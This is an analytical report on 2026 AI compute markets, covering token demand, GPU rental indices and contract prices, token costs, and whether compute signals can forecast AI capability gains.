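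The factor of 15 is a vendor's best result on one model. It may also partly reflect uneven tuning, since Quilici and colleagues note that Nvidia and other developers have made little effort to tune Hopper chips for the newest large models. Still, the direction is consistent with Li's index. A forecaster who counts only H100-equivalents will underestimate how much agentic work new chips can do.

Li expects growth in agentic capacity to slow. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, could delay the slowdown. Koparkar reports that it delivers up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt, but SemiAnalysis had not reviewed that result as of August 2026.

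### Growth in supply and demand

In May, Epoch AI expected capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year for a fixed model and fixed types of request. It took arithmetic speed as the long-run limit because arithmetic speed was growing 3.4-fold per year, more slowly than memory speed at 4.1-fold. Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives a similar growth rate of 3.3-fold per year since 2022. Li's later figures are lower for arithmetic and higher for agentic capacity.

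Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold per year, citing Google's totals and Exponential View's estimates. But Google's published total grew 6.7-fold in the year to May 2026, and its API traffic grew about 4.5-fold in the year to October. Dividing growth in tokens by growth in capacity gives the factor by which implied utilization would change in a year.

| Growth in tokens | Growth in capacity | Change in implied utilization |
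|---|---|---|
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's figure from May) | 3.4-fold | 2.9 times as high |
| 6.7-fold (Google's total) | 3.4-fold | 2 times as high |
| 6.7-fold (Google's total) | 4.6-fold (agentic capacity) | 1.5 times as high |
| 4.5-fold (Google's API) | 4.6-fold (agentic capacity) | About the same |

Epoch AI's prediction that a "compute crunch" was near depends heavily on the growth rates used. At the rates in the first row, implied utilization would rise from 3.3% to 100% in a little over three years, while at those in the last row it would never reach 100%. None of the token series measures demand for a fixed model, because providers keep moving requests to smaller or more efficient models.

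Epoch AI also looked at the heaviest users. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per employee per day if each request had 25,000 tokens of input. Some engineers at Apple may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. Roughly 14 million software engineers worldwide use AI daily. If they all used tokens at these rates, they would need between 200 million (Meta) and 4 billion (Apple) output tokens per second.

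The estimated demand of 4 billion output tokens per second assumes inputs of 25,000 tokens. The chips can serve 6 billion per second with inputs of that length, so software engineers using tokens at Apple's level would take up about two-thirds of capacity. Epoch AI warns that the chips would struggle to meet this demand with inputs of 128,000 tokens, for which capacity is only 500 million. Most engineers may also spend well below the $300 limit. Even so, one profession could plausibly multiply the world's use of tokens without any new kind of product.

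### When token counts record supply

Providers that don't have enough chips have to raise prices, limit use or let customers wait. If they limit use, the published token count for a busy hour shows how much they could serve:

tokens served = min(tokens requested, tokens the provider can serve)

Suppose a provider can serve 100 billion tokens per hour. Customers request 140 billion tokens per hour during the busy half of the day and 60 billion per hour during the quiet half. Over one busy hour and one quiet hour, the provider serves 160 billion of the 200 billion tokens requested. If requests then grow by 50%, to 210 billion and 90 billion, it serves 190 billion, which is only 19% more than before.

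If the provider then opens a data center that raises its capacity to 150 billion tokens per hour, it will serve 240 billion tokens, another 26% increase, with no change in demand. An outsider who saw only the token counts would conclude that demand rose when the data center opened.

Providers limited use in 2026. By May, Anthropic had reduced quotas during peak hours and given customers incentives to work at other times, according to Epoch AI. Such incentives can raise average utilization even if demand stays the same, because they move requests into hours when chips would have been idle. Quotas also lead some customers to use smaller models. Epoch AI expects this to continue, with the largest models going mainly to uses such as programming, where customers will pay a high price per token.

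Google was still short of capacity in July 2026, so its token totals from that period are probably a lower bound on demand. The shortage probably lasted into late 2026, but the evidence for that is thinner. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated November 18, still says that demand "continues to outstrip supply", but does not measure the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* says that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That shows strong demand from one large buyer, though a company can also spend heavily to prepare for demand it only expects. If providers lifted their peak-hour quotas and their token counts did not jump, supply would probably have caught up with demand.

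## GPU rental prices and token prices

A provider that has run out of chips can't serve more tokens, but it can charge more for them, so prices can reflect demand that token counts don't. The rent for a GPU-hour is a cost of providing AI, and the price of a million tokens is what customers pay. In 2026, rents rose while token prices fell. Phillips (2026) concluded in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that AI costs more to provide than companies can charge for it, and that the gap is widening. That doesn't follow from the two prices alone, because a chip may produce more tokens per hour than it used to.

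### Contracts from an hour to five years

The rent for a chip depends on how long the customer commits to it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) divides the market into short, medium and long contracts.

Short-term rentals last less than three months. Customers can start and end an on-demand rental whenever they like, while the provider can interrupt a spot rental when it needs the chip for someone else. Much of this capacity is what providers haven't committed to longer contracts. Spot prices can climb steeply in a shortage. In March 2026, customers were competing to pay $14 an hour for a B200 on Amazon's cloud. Index makers often use "spot" for any short-term price, including prices for rentals that the provider can't interrupt.

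Contracts of three months to about three years go mostly to AI startups, smaller developers and other businesses. Most large neoclouds want a commitment of at least one year and prefer two or three. The two sides negotiate the price in private, and the customer typically pays a quarter of it in advance.

Leading AI developers dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts. They rent whole clusters, which they help design. These clusters are often 50 or 100 megawatts, enough for about 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. The neocloud renting out the cluster can then borrow against the contract. Often a hyperscaler signs the contract and passes the compute on to the developer, because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay.

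Rents also differ by provider. Hyperscalers charge more than neoclouds, according to SemiAnalysis, because they mainly serve large companies, which rarely rent from the newer neoclouds.

### Why posted prices move last

On-demand providers usually keep their posted prices fixed for months, while occupancy, the share of on-demand chips that customers are renting, varies. A provider cuts its price if too many chips are unrented, and raises it if nearly all are rented and it expects them to stay rented at a higher price.

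Suppose a provider offers 1,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each, and customers rent 700 of them in January, 850 in February and 970 in March. In April the provider raises the price to $3. Anyone who tracked only the price would see no change until the 20% increase in April, although demand had already grown by 39% by March.

Something similar happened with the H100 in early 2026. The table comes from the price history that SemiAnalysis publishes with its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The ranges cover the middle half of the prices SemiAnalysis collected, and the composite combines market prices and survey results into one index.

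| Month | Composite index | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| December 2025 | $2.81 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–2.00 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

The on-demand price range did not change before the chips sold out. The midpoint price of one-year contracts rose 38% between October and March, from $1.70 to $2.35. A forecaster relying on on-demand prices would have had no warning of the shortage, and one relying on the composite would have seen prices fall slightly.

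Once on-demand GPUs sell out, the posted price means little because no new customer can rent at it. In early 2026, customers who already had on-demand GPUs kept them despite price increases. Occupancy is therefore the better early signal in this part of the market, but once it reaches 100%, it can't show how many more customers are waiting.

SemiAnalysis considers one-year GPU rental contracts the most sensitive gauge of a shortage. The customer and provider agree on a new price for each contract, so the price doesn't depend on when the provider updates its website. Most of the customers are not large AI developers, but large developers also sign these contracts when their own clusters aren't enough, and the extra demand soon raises the price. Five-year contracts are less useful for detecting a shortage because they are few and very large, and their prices depend on what both sides expect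 several years ahead.

### Surveys, listings and transactions

Most contracts are private, so an index maker has to ask people about them. SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers every month and checks their answers against transaction data. The survey covers the part of the market where most of the money is, but its results depend on who answers.

SemiAnalysis also has a stake in this market. It helps AI developers find GPUs to rent, arranges some of the deals that it uses to check its index, and sells access to its full price data. Its *how to price a gpu loan* tells lenders that very few rental indices besides its own are well constructed. A GPU shortage makes its contacts and data more valuable, so its reports of a shortage need confirmation from other sources.

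Listings are easier to collect, but they lag the market as other posted prices do, and there may be no customers who pay them. Indices of completed rentals use prices that customers paid, but cover only the deals that their makers can see. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of completed neocloud rentals, at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, with 36 listings from 34 providers, whose median was $3.53. The median listing was 29% higher, but this gap doesn't measure how much customers bargain, because the transaction index gives large rentals more weight and the two samples cover different providers and days.

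The composite index gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds and marketplaces, which probably explains why it is so much higher than the one-year price. It also excludes implausibly large jumps and blends in new survey results gradually. These rules protect the index from errors, but on-demand prices do jump, so the rules may also delay the index's response to real changes.

The newest indices come from Platts, the commodity-price business of S&P Global, which has long published reference prices for oil and gas. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that Platts launched 16 daily price assessments on December 1. They cover four Nvidia chips (H100, H200, B200 and B300), with on-demand and interruptible prices for each, in dollars per GPU-hour and per million output tokens. Platts doesn't broker GPUs, as far as is known, but cloud companies and traders haven't yet adopted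 its prices.

### Rents up to December 2026

One-year H100 contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023 and fell almost without interruption until October 2025. The price then recovered, and the midpoint reached $2.40 in April 2026, although most people in the industry had expected the decline to continue as Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips arrived. The completed neocloud rentals at $2.74 in October suggest that H100 rents stayed high, but they aren't one-year contracts, so they can't extend the series.

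Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, rose faster, but sources disagree about how much. The most widely quoted source is Ornn, which sells data on computing prices. Its March and April figures come from Tunguz (2026), and its May figure comes from TechNews' *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). Сизов's *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (2026) gives the later figures for Ornn and SemiAnalysis. The last column shows listed prices from a little-known index, as reported in GPU Markets' *Decomposing the B200 curve* (2026).

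| 2026 | Ornn | SemiAnalysis composite | GPU Markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $2.31 (early) | – | $6.66 (middle) |
| April | $4.95 (late) | $3.68 | $5.88 (middle) |
| May 30 | $6.11 | – | – |
| Early September | $6.38 | $5.52 | – |
| Early December | $8.92 | $6.62 | – |

In the spring, one index more than doubled while another fell by 12%. GPU Markets attributes its decline to customers moving from short rentals to contracts, based on growth in CoreWeave's order book over the same period. That may be right, but one company's order book is weak evidence. The two indices also ended up much closer together than they started, so part of both movements may be noise from small samples.

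GPU rental indices agree better over longer periods. Between September and December, Ornn's index rose by 40% and SemiAnalysis' by 20%. Silicon Data found that short-term B200 rents were 28% higher in November than in May, according to 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. A forecaster can trust the direction of these indices over half a year, but not any single index's level or its movement in a single month.

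Traders predicted the rise no better than anyone else. In June, after rents had slipped from their May peak, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that Ornn's B200 price would pass $6.11 again, but by December it was 46% above that level.

Rents for older chips also rose, but less. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that short-term rents for the A100, a chip from 2020, were 20% higher in September than in March. According to DoNews' *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), Nvidia claimed much larger increases in November, telling investors that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips at twice the original price and that B300 rents were over 60% higher than at launch.

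The claim about Hopper is hard to reconcile with the other figures. Doubling would raise a 2023 contract from $2.50 an hour to $5, nearly twice what completed H100 rentals cost in October. SemiAnalysis had reported in the spring that customers were renewing such contracts at the old price. Nvidia has an interest in high rents for its chips, and a language model wrote the DoNews item and may have left out a qualification. The doubling probably applies to only a few contracts.

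### The glut reports of November

In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reported that brokers saw AI startups quietly looking for someone to take over their servers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was returning rented chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11.

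Index makers disagreed about the effect of new restrictions on Chinese customers' remote use of Nvidia chips. Ornn's head of markets told reporters that on-demand rents had dipped once, when the restrictions took effect, while Silicon Data's head of research saw no effect on demand. The chief executive of General Compute, a neocloud, estimated that the restrictions might return 1 gigawatt of computing capacity to the market, which he considered too little to cause a serious glut.

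At SemiAnalysis' ratio of megawatts to chips, 1 gigawatt is about 480,000 GB300s, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is between 2% and 3% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2026. But most of the rest is kept by its owners or committed under long contracts, so the addition is much larger relative to the compute available to rent at any time.

SpaceX's price cut is weak evidence about the market, because even $11 is above Ornn's price for a B200, so SpaceX may have been asking too much. Unsold servers and sublets are more serious evidence. They are changes in quantity, which tends to move before price in this market, so steady price indices a few weeks after the restrictions are only mildly reassuring.

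### What long contracts imply about later rents

Contract prices also reflect expectations about future rents. From May to November, Silicon Data's short-term price for the B200 rose by 28%, its 12-month price by 22% and its 24-month price by 14%. Two-year contracts became about 11% cheaper relative to short-term rents, which suggests that buyers and sellers expect the shortage to ease.

The forecast can be made explicit. A customer who signs for five years gets the same chip for the first three years as one who signs for three, so the difference between the two contracts is the price of the last two years:

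5-year price × 60 months = 3-year price × 36 months + later price × 24 months

Ornn estimated in August that the hourly price of a B200 was 53.8% of the one-month price on a five-year contract and 69.1% on a three-year contract. These figures imply an average hourly price for years four and five of (53.8 × 60 − 69.1 × 36) / 24, or about 31% of the one-month price. The same calculation gives 47% for the H100 and 74% for the A100. Prices for older chips have already fallen a long way, so contract prices imply smaller percentage declines from here, which affects how quickly owners should write the chips off.

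These percentages are probably too low as forecasts. A provider will accept less per hour from a customer who guarantees five years of income, even if it expects rents to stay the same. The long-term prices are also estimates by Ornn's analysts, and nobody has offered to trade at them. The discount can even disappear. In April, Silicon Data found that some companies paid more than the on-demand price to secure GPUs for the future (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

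### Demand and supply in the 2026 shortage

GPU rents can rise because more people want chips or because fewer chips are available, and both happened in early 2026. On the demand side, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter, helped by its coding agent, and image and video generators used more and more tokens.

On the supply side, memory became far more expensive. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types were heading for four and five times their year-earlier levels. Server makers then raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies delayed or canceled planned clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. Credit also limited supply, since most banks would lend only if a hyperscaler or a similarly safe customer backed the contract. AI developers also renewed their rentals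 of old H100 clusters, which kept those chips off the market.

Quantities help separate the effects of supply and demand. If supply problems alone had raised rents, customers would have rented fewer GPU-hours. But the world's stock of AI compute kept growing quickly, and customers rented the new chips even as rents rose, so demand must have grown faster than supply. Expensive memory made rents rise more steeply by limiting how many new chips came online.

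The A100 data allow a more exact version of this test. From March to September, the on-demand capacity that Ornn tracks grew by 13%, and occupancy rose from 74% to 90%. The number of rented A100s therefore grew by 37% (1.13 × 90 / 74 ≈ 1.37). Customers rented more A100s even though the price was 20% higher, so demand clearly grew.

The cause of the increase is less clear. Ornn argues in its paper that open models, which anyone can download and run, keep older chips useful for longer, but acknowledges that it hasn't shown that they caused the increase. Some customers may have rented A100s because they couldn't get anything newer, so what looks like strong demand for old chips could reflect a shortage of new ones.

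### What a token costs the customer

The price of a token can mean the price of a fixed level of capability or the price of the best model available, and the two behave very differently. For fixed capability, Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that prices had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. It chose a score on a benchmark, found the cheapest model that reached it at each date, and fitted a trend. The price halves about every four months at the slowest of these rates and in a little over one month at the fastest. The fastest declines had lasted only about a year, so they are a weak basis for a forecast.

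The best model doesn't get cheaper this way, because its developer sets a new price whenever it releases a better one. A customer who always switches to the best model may never see a large price cut.

Average prices fall somewhere in between. Nvidia's chief financial officer said in November that the cost of AI tokens had dropped by nearly 60% since May. At that pace, it would fall about sixfold in a year, which is slower than the slowest of Epoch AI's trends. The periods and methods differ, but the slower decline is consistent with customers using part of their savings to buy better models.

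The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens it uses. If the price per token falls by 90%, but the new model reasons at length and uses 17 times as many tokens, the task costs 70% more. Ornn compared prices per task and found that the cheapest suitable open model usually cost about a fifth as much as a comparable closed one. At some levels of capability the closed model was cheaper, and no open model in the sample matched the best closed ones.

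Customers often pay much less than the list price, mainly because of caching. Suppose a model costs $5 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.50 per million of cached input and $25 per million of output. A typical request from a coding agent has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The table shows what that request costs with different shares of cached input.

| Share of input from the cache | Cost of the request | Average price per million tokens |
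|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.72 | $5.06 |
| 80% | $0.21 | $1.47 |
| 95% | $0.11 | $0.80 |

If the share of tokens read from cache rises from 80% to 95%, the average price falls by almost half, even though the developer's list prices haven't changed. Not all users get discounts this large. SemiAnalysis, a heavy user of Claude Code, reported paying an average of about $5 per million tokens in one week of early 2026.

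Subscriptions make the price per token even harder to see. Someone who pays $200 a month and uses a full allowance of 400 million tokens pays $0.50 per million. If the developer halves the allowance, the price doubles to $1 per million, but the subscription still costs $200 and the list price per token stays the same. Developers can change these allowances at any time. Ornn points out that subscribers pay the list price only for usage beyond their allowance. Anthropic effectively raised its prices in 2026 when it reduced its quotas for busy hours, but an index of list prices would not have recorded the increase.

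### From rent to the cost of a token

The rent for a chip and the cost of a token are linked by a simple formula:

**cost per token = rent per hour / (tokens per hour × share of time busy)**

An H100 that generates 1,000 tokens per second while busy, a round number chosen for illustration, produces 3.6 million tokens in a fully busy hour. The table uses the one-year rents of October 2025 and March 2026.

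| Rent per hour | Cost per million tokens, always busy | Cost per million tokens, busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| $1.70 | $0.47 | $0.94 |
| $2.35 | $0.65 | $1.31 |

Halving the time that GPUs are busy doubles the cost per token, while the rise in rents added only 38%. A company whose GPUs were busy 50% of the time in October could have offset the entire increase by raising that to 69%. If GPUs are busier during a shortage, that can therefore offset much of the rise in rents.

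Weak demand can also raise the cost per token by making batches smaller, so the chip produces fewer tokens per hour even if it is always busy. The formula assigns the whole rent to output tokens, although the chip spends part of its time reading input. Companies that charge separately for input can therefore sell output for less than the calculated cost and still cover their costs.

Ornn applied the same kind of calculation to published speed tests and the rents of September 1, 2026. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the results per million output tokens were:

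| Chip | Full use | More realistic use |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | $0.12 | $0.29 |
| H100 | $0.27 | $0.64 |
| H200 | $0.35 | $0.98 |
| B200 | $0.15 | $0.47 |

The realistic case, which generally assumes that users expect a prompt answer, costs 2.4 to 3.1 times as much as full use. The A100 is the cheapest despite its age because its rent is so low. But Ornn took the A100 and H100 results from tests that used different software, so the gap between them may be due more to the software than to the chips.

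The formula provides a check on Phillips's conclusion. A company's price per token is its cost per token multiplied by a markup, which has to cover research, staff and other expenses. Between May and November, B200 rental prices rose by 28% and token prices fell by about 60%. If the markup stayed the same, the number of tokens per rented hour must have grown by a factor of about 3.2 (1.28 / 0.40).

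Microsoft's fourfold gain in Copilot throughput suggests that growth of that size is possible. Lower token prices and higher rents don't show whether a developer's markup rose or fell. It rose if the developer's tokens per rented hour grew more than 3.2-fold, and shrank by more than a third if they only doubled. The largest developers also rent most of their chips on long contracts, so a rise in short-term rents takes years to reach all of their costs.

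### Reading price and quantity together

A price alone is rarely enough to identify its cause, but knowing the quantity as well rules out some explanations. The table assumes that nothing unusual happened at the same time, such as a change in how companies count tokens.

| What changes | Likely explanation | What would help to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Rents and rented GPU-hours both rise | Demand for compute is growing faster than supply | High occupancy |
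| Rents rise, rented hours fall | Chips are scarcer or cost more to provide | Memory and server prices, canceled projects |
| Rents rise, rented hours stay flat | Ambiguous: more demand for a fixed number of chips, or demand and supply problems that cancel out | Occupancy before the increase |
| Rents fall, rented hours rise | Chips are cheaper or more plentiful | Deliveries of new chips |
| Rents and rented hours both fall | Weaker demand for AI, or more efficient use of chips | Token volumes, which would keep growing in the second case |
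| Token prices and rents fall, token volumes rise | Providers are passing on cheaper compute | Stable profit margins |
| Token prices fall, token volumes and rents rise | Ambiguous: better efficiency or subsidy | Profit margins, prices at independent hosts |
| Token prices fall, token volumes stay flat | Weak demand, or customers switching to cheaper models | Prices and volumes of individual models |

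For most of 2026, the first and seventh rows applied. Demand for compute was strong, but it was unclear whether token prices fell because companies had become more efficient or because they accepted lower margins. Phillips attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would suggest that lower margins were at least part of the cause.

Spending data can help show whether more efficient chips raise or lower demand for chip time. Optimists about AI often cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in the 19th century that more efficient use of coal led Britain to burn more of it. Whether this happens with AI depends on how strongly customers respond to price. Suppose chips become three times as efficient and the price of a token falls to a third. If customers then use 3.7 times as many tokens, the industry needs about 23% more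 chip-hours. If they use only 2.4 times as many, it needs 20% fewer. Customers' spending changes by the same percentages, because the price and the chip time per token have both fallen to a third.

Spending and chip use therefore move together when prices fall because of efficiency gains, but diverge when prices fall because companies cut their margins. For example, if the price falls to a third with no gain in efficiency, and customers use 2.4 times as many tokens, they spend 20% less while the industry needs 2.4 times as many chip-hours.

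Phillips reports that businesses' use of AI surged in 2026 while their spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, which handles companies' expenses, told him that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. Together with rising GPU rents, this fits a price war better than a pure gain in efficiency. But Ramp's data cover only its own customers, whose spending may still have been growing, only more slowly. Research, training and free chatbots also use chips without appearing in any customer's bill, so they alone could have driven up rents.

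Companies that host open models offer another check, because they usually didn't develop the model and have little to gain from selling it below cost for long. If most hosts cut the price of the same open model while GPU rents rise, the likely reason is better efficiency. Lower margins are more likely if only the developers of closed models cut their prices. The comparison needs many hosts and a fixed level of service. In September 2026, Ornn found 18 to 22 hosts for each of several popular open models, and the most expensive host charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for the same model. Some hosts run a compressed version or are less reliable, so the lowest price may not be for the same product.

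## Using compute signals to forecast capability

Heavy use of AI chips looks like a sign that more capable AI is on the way. The reasoning behind that impression has three premises:

1. Heavier use of chips gives AI developers more useful compute.
2. Developers put the additional compute into better models.
3. More compute improves models at a predictable rate.

The case for predicting capability from utilization rates, token counts and GPU rental prices rests on the premises above, each of which is only partly true. It also assumes that use rises before capability does, but in early 2026 capability rose first.

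### Utilization has a ceiling

A developer that raises its utilization does get more useful compute from the same chips, but it can't keep doing so. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then raising utilization from u₁ to u₂ is worth

years of growth = ln(u₂ / u₁) / ln(g).

The table applies this to three improvements in MFU. It uses the annual growth rates of the compute in newly sold chips (2.5-fold), the world's serving capacity as Epoch AI projected it in May 2026 (3.4-fold), and OpenAI's computing power (4-fold).

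| Improvement in MFU | At 2.5-fold growth | At 3.4-fold growth | At 4-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 21% to 40% | 8 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| From 40% to 80% | 9 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| From 11% to 40% | 17 months | 13 months | 11 months |

The middle row is optimistic, since ByteDance's 55% is the highest MFU among the large training runs discussed earlier. The last row shows what xAI would gain by raising its reported 11% to the level of a strong competitor. Gaining a year's worth of growth without buying a chip would be a large advantage for a company racing others, but it can happen only once. After that, the company's useful compute can grow only as fast as its chip capacity.

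Over longer periods the effect almost disappears, since five years of 3.4-fold growth multiply compute by about 450.

Utilization can also fall while models get better. Google trained PaLM in 2022 at an MFU of 46%. DeepSeek trained its V3 model at about 22% of its chips' 8-bit peak, or 34% of their 16-bit peak. Epoch AI estimates that PaLM scores 115 on the ECI and the March 2025 version of V3 scores 137. Falling utilization will become an even less reliable sign of slowing progress as developers do more reinforcement learning, which has a low MFU.

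### How little of the compute trains the next model

At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.7 million of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then running, or 11%. About half of its compute that year went to research and training, or about 5% of the world's compute. If the final training runs of released models took a tenth of that, they used about 0.5% of the world's running compute. OpenAI could double the size of those runs without noticeably changing a worldwide utilization rate.

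The figure of a tenth comes from Denain and Wu, who compared three companies. Two of the companies, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
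| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu estimated how many operations each released model required, converted these into GPU-hours using an assumed MFU, and multiplied by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3 per hour. A run costs 2.3 times as much at an assumed MFU of 15% as at 35%, and its share of spending increases by the same factor. The figure for MiniMax also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%.

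These figures are shares of spending, not of operations. Experiments waste a larger share of their chip time than a carefully prepared final run, because jobs fail and researchers stop to look for bugs. If OpenAI's final runs had an MFU of 30% and everything else 10%, the final runs would have performed 24% of the operations for 9.6% of the money. Both MFU values are invented, but the final runs' share of operations was probably larger than their share of spending.

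The rest of the R&D compute goes to experiments, synthetic training data and models that are never released. Some of this work finds the methods that make later models better, so total R&D compute is a better basis for a forecast than the size of the final run. But outsiders mostly see the size of the whole fleet. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose from 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 386,000 in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. If 50% of it went to R&D in 2025, and we assume 70% did in 2024, then R&D compute grew 3.2-fold in 2025 while the fleet grew 4.5-fold. A surge in customers can even slow research if the developer has to serve them with chips that its researchers wanted.

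Total GPU use can stay almost flat while the work the GPUs are doing changes substantially. In August 2026, OpenAI saw preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it was developing, might have critical hacking abilities, and restricted it to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the following week, this reduced the GPUs assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models by 59.2%. Those assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline. These percentages imply that Astra-class models' share of reinforcement learning GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%. Someone watching only OpenAI's overall utilization would have missed the change to its most advanced model.

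Spending by individual developers is the most useful of the public figures. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so computing power should have grown somewhat faster than spending, though rising chip rental prices in 2026 worked against this.

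That growth can't continue at the same pace indefinitely either, because a developer's share of the world's compute is limited. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the compute running at the end of 2025. In a simple example from Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% within five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips, and sustaining 4-fold growth would require companies to more than double their capital expenditure every year.

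### What additional compute buys

More compute makes a better model if nothing else changes. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, on roughly the same amount of text, so the largest took about 50 times as much compute as the smallest. Epoch AI gives them ECI scores of 115, 125 and 128, an average gain of about 2 points per doubling of compute.

At this rate, a developer that raised its MFU from 40% to 80% and used the entire gain to train a bigger model would add about 2 points to its score. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, which would add 4 or 5 points a year. The best score has been rising by 14 or 15 points a year, so most of the progress would have come from something other than larger training runs. The calculation is rough, because the uncertainty in each score is often more than 10 points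 and enlarging a model without training it on more text is not the best use of compute. But the result agrees with the 6 points a year that models without reasoning gained.

Time horizons show the same thing more directly. The table lists models for which Epoch AI has both METR's measurement and an estimate of training compute.

| Model | Released | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Time horizon (minutes) |
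|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 27 | 19 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 34 | 56 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 66 | 137 |
| Qwen2-72B | June 2024 | 3.0 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 | 18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 4.2 | 54 |

GPT-5 took about three times as much compute to train as GPT-4, and its time horizon is 26 times as long. Kimi K2 Thinking took 40% more than Qwen2-72B, and its horizon is 24 times as long. Grok 4 took more than seven times as much as GPT-5, yet its measured horizon is slightly shorter. The margins of error are wide enough that Grok 4's horizon may be the longer one, and the estimate of GPT-5's compute could be off by a factor of three. Even so, ranking the two models by training compute would not have predicted the order of their measured horizons.

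The training estimates understate how much compute matters. They leave out the experiments that led to the better methods and the compute a reasoning model uses when it answers. Some of the smaller developers also learned from the output of larger models. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. If that is common, part of the compute behind a model with a low training estimate was used in someone else's data center.

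The table does rule out a fixed exchange rate between compute and capability. Epoch AI's analysis of the ECI shows how badly such a rate can fail. It fits two lines to the best score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025, one straight and one that bends once. The best fit bends in April 2024, when growth rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5. Growth in time horizons also sped up by 40% around October 2024. Extending the earlier ECI trend in April 2024 from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 127 would have given a forecast of about 141 for mid-November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

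Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Compute doesn't explain it well, since OpenAI's computing power grew about as fast in 2024 as in 2025 and the largest training runs stayed on roughly the same trend. An abrupt speed-up is fairly well supported, but not certain. The analysis uses only 17 record scores, and the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold and could have begun at any time between March 2023 and August 2024. Epoch AI also didn't test a smooth curve, which might fit the scores equally well.

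### If compute growth slows

In an essay written after mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth was likely to slow soon. A developer can rent a few hundred GPUs immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the decision to invest and the finished model. Investors want to see returns before they commit to the next step, so they wait longer each time. If OpenAI's compute had kept growing 2.2-fold a year, as it was at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With the longer delays, it would have one around 2035.

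The slowdown hadn't come by late 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic was growing even faster. Financing doesn't seem to be the immediate obstacle, as Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case. But the argument about construction times concerned the direction of the trend, so a few years of very fast growth don't refute it.

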